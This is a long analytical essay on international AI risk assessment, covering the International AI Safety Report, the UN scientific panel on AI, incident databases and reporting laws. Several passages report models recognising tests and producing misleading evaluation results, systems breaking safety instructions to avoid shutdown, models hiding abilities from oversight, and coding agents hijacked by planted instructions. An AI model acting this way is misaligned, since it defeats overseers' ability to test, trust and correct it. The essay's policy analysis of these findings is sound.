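The Safety Report's treatment of biological weapons shows how well it keeps up with new evidence. In May 2024, Bengio and his team listed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks that could emerge, and said researchers disagreed about how likely they were. By January 2025, they could cite experiments in which a model sometimes did better than experts with internet access at planning how to produce biological weapons. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium.

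The October 2025 update cited a study in which models were better at troubleshooting virology lab protocols than 94% of the experts tested. It also reported that three developers had released new models with extra protections. Anthropic and OpenAI had not established that their models could help a novice build a weapon, but they couldn't rule it out. Google DeepMind judged that its model had enough knowledge to count as an early warning sign. Bengio and colleagues still called the evidence limited and contested, because many of the studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated.

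The finding was much the same in February 2026. Multiple developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out the risk, and it remained hard to say how far practical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting materials, would still stop an attacker.

The report did reasonably well as an assessment. Its wording grew stronger as the evidence did, and the writers kept saying how weak much of that evidence was. But it came late as a warning, because the companies had already made their decisions public. Anthropic had announced its protections in May 2025, five months before the Key Update described them. The update contributed by putting three companies' decisions side by side, which made it harder to dismiss any one of them as a firm being overcautious or advertising how powerful its model was.

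The finding that models can recognise tests changed faster. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a small number of studies in which models had recognised that they were being evaluated and produced misleading results. They stressed that the evidence came mainly from laboratories. Less than four months later, they wrote that this behaviour had become more common. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose priorities are linked to the Safety Report's chapters, reported that models can now "often" detect tests. It also described models finding loopholes in evaluations as a leading concern among the people who build them.

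In ten months, the experts went from describing a few laboratory studies to describing a routine problem with safety testing. A government that read only the first Key Update would now badly underestimate the problem. But the experts wrote only "more common" and "often", and a regulator deciding how far to trust a company's test results would need a rate.

Qualifications can also get lost between publications. The October update reported that an AI system in a US government competition had found 77% of the "synthetic" vulnerabilities in a large body of code, meaning flaws created for the competition. The 2026 executive summary gives what appears to be the same result as 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". A hurried official would probably take this to mean that AI can find most of the flaws in ordinary programs, which the competition didn't show. Such mistakes are a risk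 of condensing evidence for busy readers, which is a large part of the Safety Report's job.

### What country backing means

The United States had a nominee on the panel for the January 2025 edition, Saif Khan of the Commerce Department, and another on the July 2025 list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists no American nominee on its panel and gives the number of nominating countries as 29, down from 30.

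When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not comment, so it is unclear whether the government objected to the content. It may have been retreating from international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

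A country that backs the Safety Report has nominated somebody to the panel, and that person has given technical feedback. The published rules have no step for governments to sign or adopt anything. In an article on the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues wrote loosely of the "backing of 30 countries". The announcement of the 2026 edition, distributed by PR Newswire, more precisely described the edition as backed by a panel of nominees. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any supporting government.

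China's presence on the list therefore doesn't mean that its government accepts the chapter on loss of control, and the absence of the United States doesn't mean that it rejects the chapter.

The American withdrawal probably did little to weaken the report's evidence, since Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition and many of its writers work at American universities. The harm is mainly political. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, but no nominee now has the task of promoting the findings inside its government, and officials there can more easily treat the Safety Report as the work of other countries.

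One advantage of weak backing was that the United States could leave without stopping publication. If the Safety Report had needed line-by-line approval, the United States could have blocked the summary or forced months of bargaining over it.

### Scope, company evidence and the chair

Seoighe's complaint about missing topics had some effect at first. In the interim report, Bengio defended the decision to cover only general-purpose AI but promised more on the environment and the global "AI divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits. The January 2025 edition had sections on the environment, bias, privacy, copyright and the divide in AI research.

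The 2026 edition then dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio explained that after extensive consultation the team had narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He said that scientific understanding is most limited there, and that the UN Panel and others could cover the broader effects. This seems reasonable, because thirty writers can follow a few fast-moving risks more closely than every effect of AI on society, and the evidence dilemma is worst for the newest risks.

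The narrower scope has drawbacks. It excludes systems built for a single purpose, such as recognising faces, however much harm they do. The boundary is also a little arbitrary, because Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose on the grounds that people can adapt such models to many tasks. The writers also say openly that they don't try to weigh AI's benefits fully against its risks in any edition. A minister deciding whether to restrict a technology needs to compare the two, and has to look elsewhere for a full account of the benefits.

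The reliance on company evidence is harder to defend against. Bengio excluded private-sector input from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although the writers still cited companies' research. He then asked companies for evidence because they were driving most of the advances and doing much of the research on risk. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition and 18 reviewed the 2026 edition. The list of reviewers for 2026 added OpenAI but no longer included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, which left no Chinese company on it.

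Reviewers can't dictate the text, so the sources are the larger worry. In the first Key Update, an asterisk marks every source published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. The update describes how AI could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example by explaining how to obtain pathogens or fix laboratory errors, and all five sources it cites for this have asterisks.

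AI companies have the models and often run the most relevant tests, so the International AI Safety Report would be much less informative if it ignored their results. Its asterisks show which results came from companies, so readers can discount them if they want to. This is better than hiding the companies' involvement, but readers can't tell from an asterisk whether a result is right or what else the company found and didn't publish. Bengio's team has no power to demand unpublished data, so if a company discovered a dangerous capability and said nothing, the team would have no formal way of finding out.

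Authority over the report is concentrated in its chair, Bengio. He chooses the writers and senior advisers, sets the scope and settles disputes, and he has chaired every publication in the series. He is also a prominent advocate in the debate he is summarising, and has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether a different chair would have written a calmer report from the same studies.

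The rules offer some protection by requiring the writers to state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and present the debate objectively. Bengio has also recruited people who don't share his outlook, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser who is well known for arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do. The text is also fairly restrained. In February 2026 it still described current systems as lacking the capabilities for a loss of control, which would be surprising if the chair were intent on raising the alarm.

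None of this removes the chair's power, and it probably shouldn't. Someone has to be able to add a note about o3 in the last weeks before publication, or keep a finding that one government dislikes. A committee with equal votes would depend less on one person's judgement but would be slower. Changing the chair from time to time might be a better remedy, and it would show readers how much the conclusions depend on who holds the post. For now the dependence is growing, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, and anyone who distrusts his judgement has a reason to discount both the report and the panel.

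## How the UN scientific panel on AI works

Bengio has much less power on the UN Panel than over the Safety Report. He shares the chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They didn't choose the other 38 members, and no published rule gives them final authority over the text. The Panel's basic rules come from a four-page resolution, A/RES/79/325, which governments adopted by consensus in August 2025.

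### The mandate

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so none speaks for a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The members' main duty is to write one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Like the IPCC's reports, it must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other groups. The co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

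The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research. It has no mandate to test models itself and, like the Safety Report, no right to demand information from companies. Its members may consult outside experts informally. The UN's *FAQ* about the Panel repeatedly calls it an early-warning system, but the resolution doesn't use that phrase or include a procedure for raising an alarm.

The closest thing to such a procedure is the thematic brief, which the Panel can write whenever it thinks one is necessary. The wording provides for one annual summary report "including thematic briefs", which could mean that the briefs are chapters of that report. The Panel takes this to mean that it can publish briefs separately as issues arise, and it did so in September 2026 with its brief on the Hugging Face breach. A government that disliked a brief could argue that it should only have appeared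 in the annual report.

The resolution also limits the Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel's July report therefore leaves out military AI, autonomous weapons, and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. This boundary is awkward because a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen could presumably help an army do the same, but the Panel may warn only about non-military misuse.

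Governments gave the Panel no budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to staff it from existing resources. States, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose publicly.

The General Assembly may decide whether the Panel continues at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The current members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could close the Panel well before those terms end. By the time the review starts, the Panel will probably have produced only one full annual report. The resolution doesn't set out what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

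### What changed in the negotiations

The first draft, dated 19 March 2025, set a more ambitious goal for speed. The Oxford paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) quotes it as calling for "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field". By June the draft no longer included that phrase and provided for one report a year plus the briefs. The briefs preserve some of the idea, but the final resolution does not require the Panel to work quickly.

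Later drafts of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, from June and 17 July, show what governments gained and gave up over the summer.

| Provision | June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Final text, 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Encourages candidates to disclose them | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure |
| Nominations by governments | Secretary-General gives them "due consideration" | No mention | "Due consideration" again |
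| Limits on membership | None | Two per affiliation; no UN staff | Two per affiliation or nationality; no UN staff |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public |
| Briefings to the General Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Political follow-up in 2027 | A chapter on AI governance in the Compact review | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
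| Future of the Panel | Assembly must review it | Assembly may decide whether it continues | Assembly may decide whether it continues |

The protections for independence mostly grew stronger, as disclosure became compulsory and donations became public. Governments lost their say in nominations in July but regained it at the last stage. The planned declaration was reduced to consultations.

The drafts don't show who asked for each change, but the return of government nominations fits what the developing countries wanted, and the stricter disclosure fits the European position. When the Assembly adopted the text, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up on capacity-building,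 which means helping poorer countries develop and govern AI.

None of the three versions specifies how the 40 experts should settle a disagreement, how many must agree to reach a consensus, or whether outsiders must review a draft. Oweke, the former negotiator for the developing countries, wrote in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the co-chairs and vice-chairs would have to work out such rules. Those rules largely determine whether a panel can issue a warning that some of its members think is premature.

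### Choosing the members

The UN held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office, and UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 of the applicants.

The panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. They include a philosopher, a physicist who studies space radiation, and an expert on children's rights online. Going by the short biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page, only a handful work mainly on the safety of the most advanced models. The panel's breadth suits a report on AI's overall effects on society better than a quick judgement on whether a new model is dangerous, for which most members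 would have to rely on a few colleagues.

The General Assembly voted on the list on 12 February 2026. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 countries voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

The United States had let the August resolution pass without a vote, but it insisted on one for the appointments. Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. She also objected to the way the UN had chosen the members, which she called nontransparent.

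The complaint about authority is weak if taken literally, because the Panel can't make regulations or even recommend them. A better version is that governments tend to base rules on the accepted assessment, so whoever writes it has some influence over the rules. The complaint about transparency is fairer. The UN has published general criteria, such as outstanding expertise and geographical balance, but these give a rejected applicant little idea of why the reviewers preferred someone else.

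Ukraine abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, who works for the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank. It couldn't vote against him alone because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Under this rule, no government can block an expert whose views it dislikes, but it also means nobody can remove a member with a real conflict of interest at this stage.

The United Kingdom voted in favour. In probably the most useful suggestion of the day, its representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

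### The report of 1 July 2026

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report four months later, just before the first Global Dialogue. In June, Bengio explained the process to the General Assembly in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members ranked seven working groups and joined the ones they felt best placed to help. The groups covered AI science, uses in fields such as health and farming, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, personal wellbeing and child safety, and governance. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say over its conclusions, and any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

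Halfway through, the whole Panel met in Madrid for three days. It formed an editorial group there, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to handle urgent decisions about the text. Members also held more than 60 online meetings. According to the UN's transcript, Ressa told reporters at the launch that members had written the report in about a month and a half, and that its figures ran through May.

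That is fast. The delay between the latest evidence and publication is roughly half the Safety Report's. But the Panel describes no formal outside review of the draft, and Bengio said it might set up consultation with other experts later. Reviews as long as the IPCC's would have taken most of the Panel's four months.

The most alarming findings concern agents, AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. The Panel reports that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that in laboratory tests some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Current oversight can't reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions. Agents are also easy to attack. Attackers got widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by planting instructions in documents or code that the agents read.

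On cybersecurity, the Panel describes how a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to find and exploit bugs before developers fix them.

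Other harms in the report are already widespread. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, and several documented deaths involved chatbots that flattered and agreed with their users. AI works poorly or not at all in most of the world's 7,000 languages. A Tigrinya machine translation, for example, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Tigrinya is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

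Most of this is an assessment of what AI does now. The Panel comes closest to a warning where it writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gives no date or probability. In a UN press release, Bengio said more directly that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. But being unable to rule out a harm is different from having evidence that it is coming, and a government would probably want to know which the Panel meant.

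The Panel also lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity, environmental effects and biological weapons. On jobs, it cites American data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 15% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect. Productivity forecasts range from a gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines took over nearly all work.

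The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, technical standards and company codes, and found little evidence about how well any of them work. This is perhaps the most serious gap for early warning, because even if the Panel identified a danger in time, it often couldn't tell a government which measures had reduced similar dangers before.

The Panel can't make recommendations. At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why it hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because the US government had just lifted an order that had taken two Anthropic models off the market. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the Panel's work very political and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. They are probably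 right about a yearly survey, but the rule is more of a handicap in an emergency, when officials want to know what to do within days.

The report's disclaimer describes the content as "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". At the launch, Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on". These can't both be exactly true, because if the text held only what all 40 members accepted, each of them could endorse every point. The disclaimer is presumably the more careful description, but it leaves readers unable to tell how many members supported a given sentence. In the Safety Report, by contrast, a dissenter can add a note.

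The UN had promised the Panel's first annual report for July 2026 in its FAQ. The Panel published a report that it called preliminary, and its first full annual report is now due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### How independent the Panel is

The Panel has the strongest case for independence from governments. It does not need any government to approve its text. Its members are UN experts on mission, a status that required each of them to promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Governments can still apply pressure in slower ways, since they pay for much of the work, set the date of the meeting it must report to, and can end the Panel in the coming review.

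Some members also work closely with their own governments. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. A member's promise of independence is hard to check when their regular job includes advising a government, though these roles don't mean that either man takes orders.

Independence from companies is more doubtful. Four of the 40 members work mainly for American technology firms, one each at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The resolution limits members per affiliation, not per industry, so this is allowed. These four couldn't get a finding adopted on their own, but they might be able to block one, depending on how many objections it takes to break a "broad consensus", a number the Panel hasn't published.

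The EU (2025) set a stricter standard for the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. Under its regulation, experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems, which would have excluded all four. The EU's *Rules of procedure* (2025) also require that panel to adopt written rules, including rules on voting. The panel can alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

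One reason to include people from industry is that they understand how companies build and test advanced models. But, as with the industry members in the Oxford plan, their employers decide what they may share, so the Panel may take on the conflict of interest without getting the information that would best justify it. The July report also makes the conflict hard to notice, because it lists members by name and country but not by employer. One box praises the benefits of open models and names model families from Meta, Google and the Sberbank group, all of which have employees on the Panel. The mentions are probably harmless, but readers should be able to see the connection without looking up the members on another website.

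A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden compared how other scientific bodies handle such conflicts (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). They note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes a leading AI research conference for a similar role, adds that the IPCC publishes its conflicts policy in detail, so everyone knows what experts must declare.

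UN Panel members have to disclose their interests too, both as candidates and while they serve. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations, name a committee to read them, or set a rule for when a member should step aside. The Panel is roughly comparable to the IPCC on publication, but the larger weakness is that outsiders don't know whether anyone acts on the declarations.

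The funding raises the same problem. The Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor whose money comes from the technology industry, and says it couldn't have done its work without them. It doesn't give amounts or conditions, or distinguish money from help in kind. All three countries have nationals among the members, which isn't surprising with 37 countries represented. Still, Bengio asked governments in his June briefing to fund more meetings like the one in Madrid, so the Panel needs its donors.

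The issue returned in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed the AI companies it assesses. Such ties don't show that a donor changed a finding. But if the UN had published the amounts donated and the members' declarations in July, readers could have judged the allegation for themselves.

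The Panel is formally independent of the UN. The UN states in its FAQ that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The UN's university employed the three people who helped edit and draft the report, but they took instructions on content from the Panel. Nine more UN staff served as rapporteurs.

According to Oweke, UN bodies compete for mandates and money, so governments were unwilling to give the panel's secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the UN's agencies more widely. The head of that office nonetheless coordinates the secretariat, with support from other agencies.

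The report treats the UN favourably. The Panel starts by assuming that the UN is the foremost global forum on risks of this scale. It calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between companies, governments and scientists, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* criticises the fund as the Panel's own answer to the concentration of AI power. This overstates the Panel's claim, which is only that the fund "may help". Still, since the Panel avoids recommendations, readers might have expected it to avoid speaking favourably of its host's proposals too. Forty people working with UN staff toward a UN meeting could easily have come to see the UN as part of the solution, even if nobody at the UN approved the text.

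### The July criticisms and the best available reply

Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, and Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that first recommended creating it. They mainly object that the Panel asks readers to trust its members as scientists without showing how they reached their conclusions. This objection seems plainly right. The report does not explain how members weighed evidence, ranked topics or handled disagreement. Bengio's briefing in June gave useful information about meetings but did not answer those questions.

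They also argue that the Panel smoothed over disagreement, although it describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement. They are right that the report doesn't show any disagreements among the members, but it is quite open about disputes in the research, such as the conflicting studies of jobs and the very wide range of economic forecasts. Disagreements among members may matter more to a policymaker, because a finding is a weaker basis for an expensive law if ten of the 40 experts doubted it than if they all accepted it.

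Critics also object to the Panel's sources. The Panel warns that companies largely design the tests of their own models, but it relies on much the same kind of evidence for its claims about what AI can do. For example, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a security blog, points out that the report's box about Mythos draws its claims from two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's programme. The blogger calls this a closed circle of marketing.

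That is too harsh, because Mozilla is a separate organisation reporting on repairs to its own browser, and the figures may well be correct. A panel that reads only existing research also has little choice but to use the developer's work when the developer has published most of it. But the panel could have marked company sources, as the Safety Report's first Key Update did with asterisks.

Most of the report's seven subject chapters deal with topics such as schools, wages, privacy, language and children, and its summary of risks opens with abuse images and mental health. Tucker and colleagues are therefore less convincing when they claim that the report puts catastrophic risk first and covers everyday harms much more thinly. Their narrower criticism, that the Panel didn't explain how it chose its priorities, is sound. Members picked their own working groups, so the emphasis could partly reflect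 who was on the Panel.

Their proposals include a published method with a threshold for consensus, records of the Panel's deliberations, calibrated language, a committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding. Most of these wouldn't slow the Panel down, because it would need to write the rules only once. But publishing detailed records for every brief would take time, and members might speak less freely if they expected their governments or employers to read what they said.

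In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises a more basic objection, to the Panel's definition of AI. He compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea that somebody designs the autonomy. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

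Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI seem to come from nowhere and distracts from the companies that decide how it behaves. He connects it to Bengio's concern about systems that act in ways their designers don't expect, and thinks such warnings work as free advertising for the industry.

Salvaggio is right about the wording, which could matter because lawmakers borrow definitions, as the EU did from the OECD. A warning also needs someone who can act on it, and for most AI risks that is mainly the developer. But the definition seems to have done little damage to the rest of the report. The Panel writes elsewhere that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which it blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. A warning that serves as advertising for a company can still be true.

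The Panel doesn't seem to have answered either article directly. Two weeks before Salvaggio wrote, Bengio had addressed a similar point at the launch, telling reporters that AI was "not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives that society can change. If the Panel agrees, it could add one clause to its definition in 2027 to include the makers.

The best reply to Tucker and colleagues is that the report was preliminary. The Panel's 40 members were strangers to one another, and they had four months, no rulebook and a deadline they hadn't set. Ressa had told governments in June that "consensus has a cost" and that the report would represent the minimum of the Panel's concern. Bengio had promised to refine the process and mentioned outside consultation. These circumstances are a good excuse for the missing review and a fair one for the missing method, but they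 don't explain why the UN left out the amounts its donors gave, which somebody in the secretariat must have known.

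## Observatories, incident reports and access to company information

Both panels rely on evidence that others gather, so whether they can warn of anything new depends on who records AI incidents, who tests the newest models, and how much of the findings reaches people outside the companies. Most of the public record comes from newspapers. Companies hold much of the remaining evidence. Recent laws and agreements give outsiders access to some of it, but almost none of that goes to an international body.

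### From newspaper stories to incident counts

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the closest thing to an official international observatory for AI harms. It draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor selects the events that involve AI topics, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, at a rate of about 1,000 a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

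Language models then sort the events. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights, damage to property or a disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A small model discards events that look unrelated, and a larger one labels the rest. The models also label each article separately, and if most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event's label changes. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if the models label two of its three articles as hazards.

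Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It also compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the database to avoid duplicates. All of these models come from OpenAI, so they help classify incidents that OpenAI caused. This is an odd arrangement for an observatory, though it probably has little effect on which stories are included.

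The process runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier, so an incident can appear within a week of the first news story. Neither panel works nearly that fast. The hazard category also helps with early warning because it can include near misses.

But the OECD doesn't verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some of the world's AI incidents. It gives the daily total as around ten incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another, without explaining the difference. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event, so a long-running scandal can be counted several times. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabelling the older records, so comparisons across that date are unreliable for now.

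### Why a rising count may only mean more coverage

If newspapers published twice as many AI stories next year while AI did the same amount of harm, the monitor would still record more incidents. On the OECD's lower figure, 1,000 AI events a day yield about ten incidents and hazards, so 2,000 events would yield about 20. The extra ten would be real, but journalists would have ignored them the year before. Anyone who looked only at the total would think AI had become twice as dangerous.

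The OECD says on the website of its AI incidents monitor that incidents appear to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer. AI news includes product launches, lawsuits and stock prices, so a boom in AI investment would lower the share even if AI caused just as much harm. A better measure would be the number of harms per million uses of a system, but only the companies know how often people use their systems.

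Trends within the coverage have the same weakness. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rise, some fall and some come and go. Using shares removes the effect of a general increase in AI journalism, but a theme's share can still fall because editors have lost interest in it.

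The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies more on people. Volunteers submit reports, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Editors can follow a complicated case for months, which is difficult for the OECD's database because of its four-day window. The two databases use much the same sources, though. The AI Incident Database's analysis of incident journalism describes news reporting as central but imperfect, and raises the question of how bias may have shaped the coverage. If both databases list an incident, they may well have relied on the same newspaper, so the second entry adds little confirmation.

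These databases are good at showing that a kind of harm exists and has occurred in several countries. For a warning, that can matter more than the total number of cases. A bank regulator can learn something useful from the first few cases of a new type of fraud, even if nobody knows how many others went unreported. The databases can't show how often a harm occurs, and they don't include incidents that companies have kept to themselves.

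### A common form for reports

Databases and regulators describe incidents in different ways, which makes their records hard to combine. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers a standard form with 29 criteria. Governments can use the form while keeping their own rules about what must happen after a report. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the framework to the public with a case in which a scammer used deepfakes of Brad Pitt to deceive a woman.

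If the police, a bank and a social media company all recorded that scam in the same way, an analyst could connect it with similar scams elsewhere. The OECD is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Both changes would make the monitor less dependent on journalists. But the framework doesn't require anyone to report incidents, and the people with the most damaging information would presumably be the least likely to do so.

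### The Global AI Observatory

In July 2023, six researchers, including Geoff Mulgan of University College London and Thomas Malone of MIT, proposed a much more ambitious observatory. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York (separate from the Carnegie Endowment), published their plan as *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. The paper presented the observatory as a step the world could agree on immediately and that serious regulation would need later. Governments can't regulate what they don't understand, and the researchers thought governments understood very little about AI.

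In the outline that the Carnegie Council (2023) published, the observatory would have maintained four registries. The first two would have covered adverse incidents and new, emerging and anticipated applications of AI. The other two would have tracked the history of AI systems, including how people had tested them, and the origins of data, code and models. In a version of the plan for the magazine Noema, the group listed six areas of work, the first of which was a standard database of incidents. It also wanted shared indicators of where money was going, which systems affected the most people and how much time people spent with them.

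An annual report would have analysed the year's main developments and the choices facing governments. It would also have included scenarios for technologies likely to come into use within two or three years. That horizon is sensible because a warning would give a legislature a chance to act.

The Carnegie Council put the idea to the UN's technology envoy in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, and Adam Day of the UN University discussed it in a 2024 book. No government or international body appears to have carried it out, though parts of the plan exist under other names. The OECD monitor resembles the incident registry, and both scientific panels publish yearly reports. The registry of anticipated applications, arguably the part that would have helped most with warnings, is still missing. It would require companies to disclose what they were about to release, and they have good commercial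 reasons not to.

### Who must report, and to whom

Governments have begun to require reports from the largest AI developers so that officials don't have to rely on journalists to uncover problems. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) describe seven dimensions of designing such a system, the first being its policy goal. They define an incident broadly, as an event that caused harm or could have. A system meant for early warning needs this broad definition to include near misses.

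California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU AI Act has its own rule for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models).

| Law | Deadline for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
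| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

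New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, though California requires a report within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. The period starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply with the law and still report months after the event.

California also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside testing and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Many smaller incidents that would be useful warning signs probably fall below these thresholds.

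None of the three laws requires a report to an international body. The EU's AI Office covers 27 countries, but it is a regulator for the EU. California's officials may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the details combined and made anonymous. The UN Panel could use this summary in its annual report, but it would be of little use for a brief on an incident from the previous week.

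The G7 countries have set up a voluntary international framework for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents* says the G7 framework is meant to let outsiders compare what companies do to reduce risks. That could be useful for the Safety Report, but a government wouldn't learn from it that an agent has just broken into one of its websites.

### The Medicare breach

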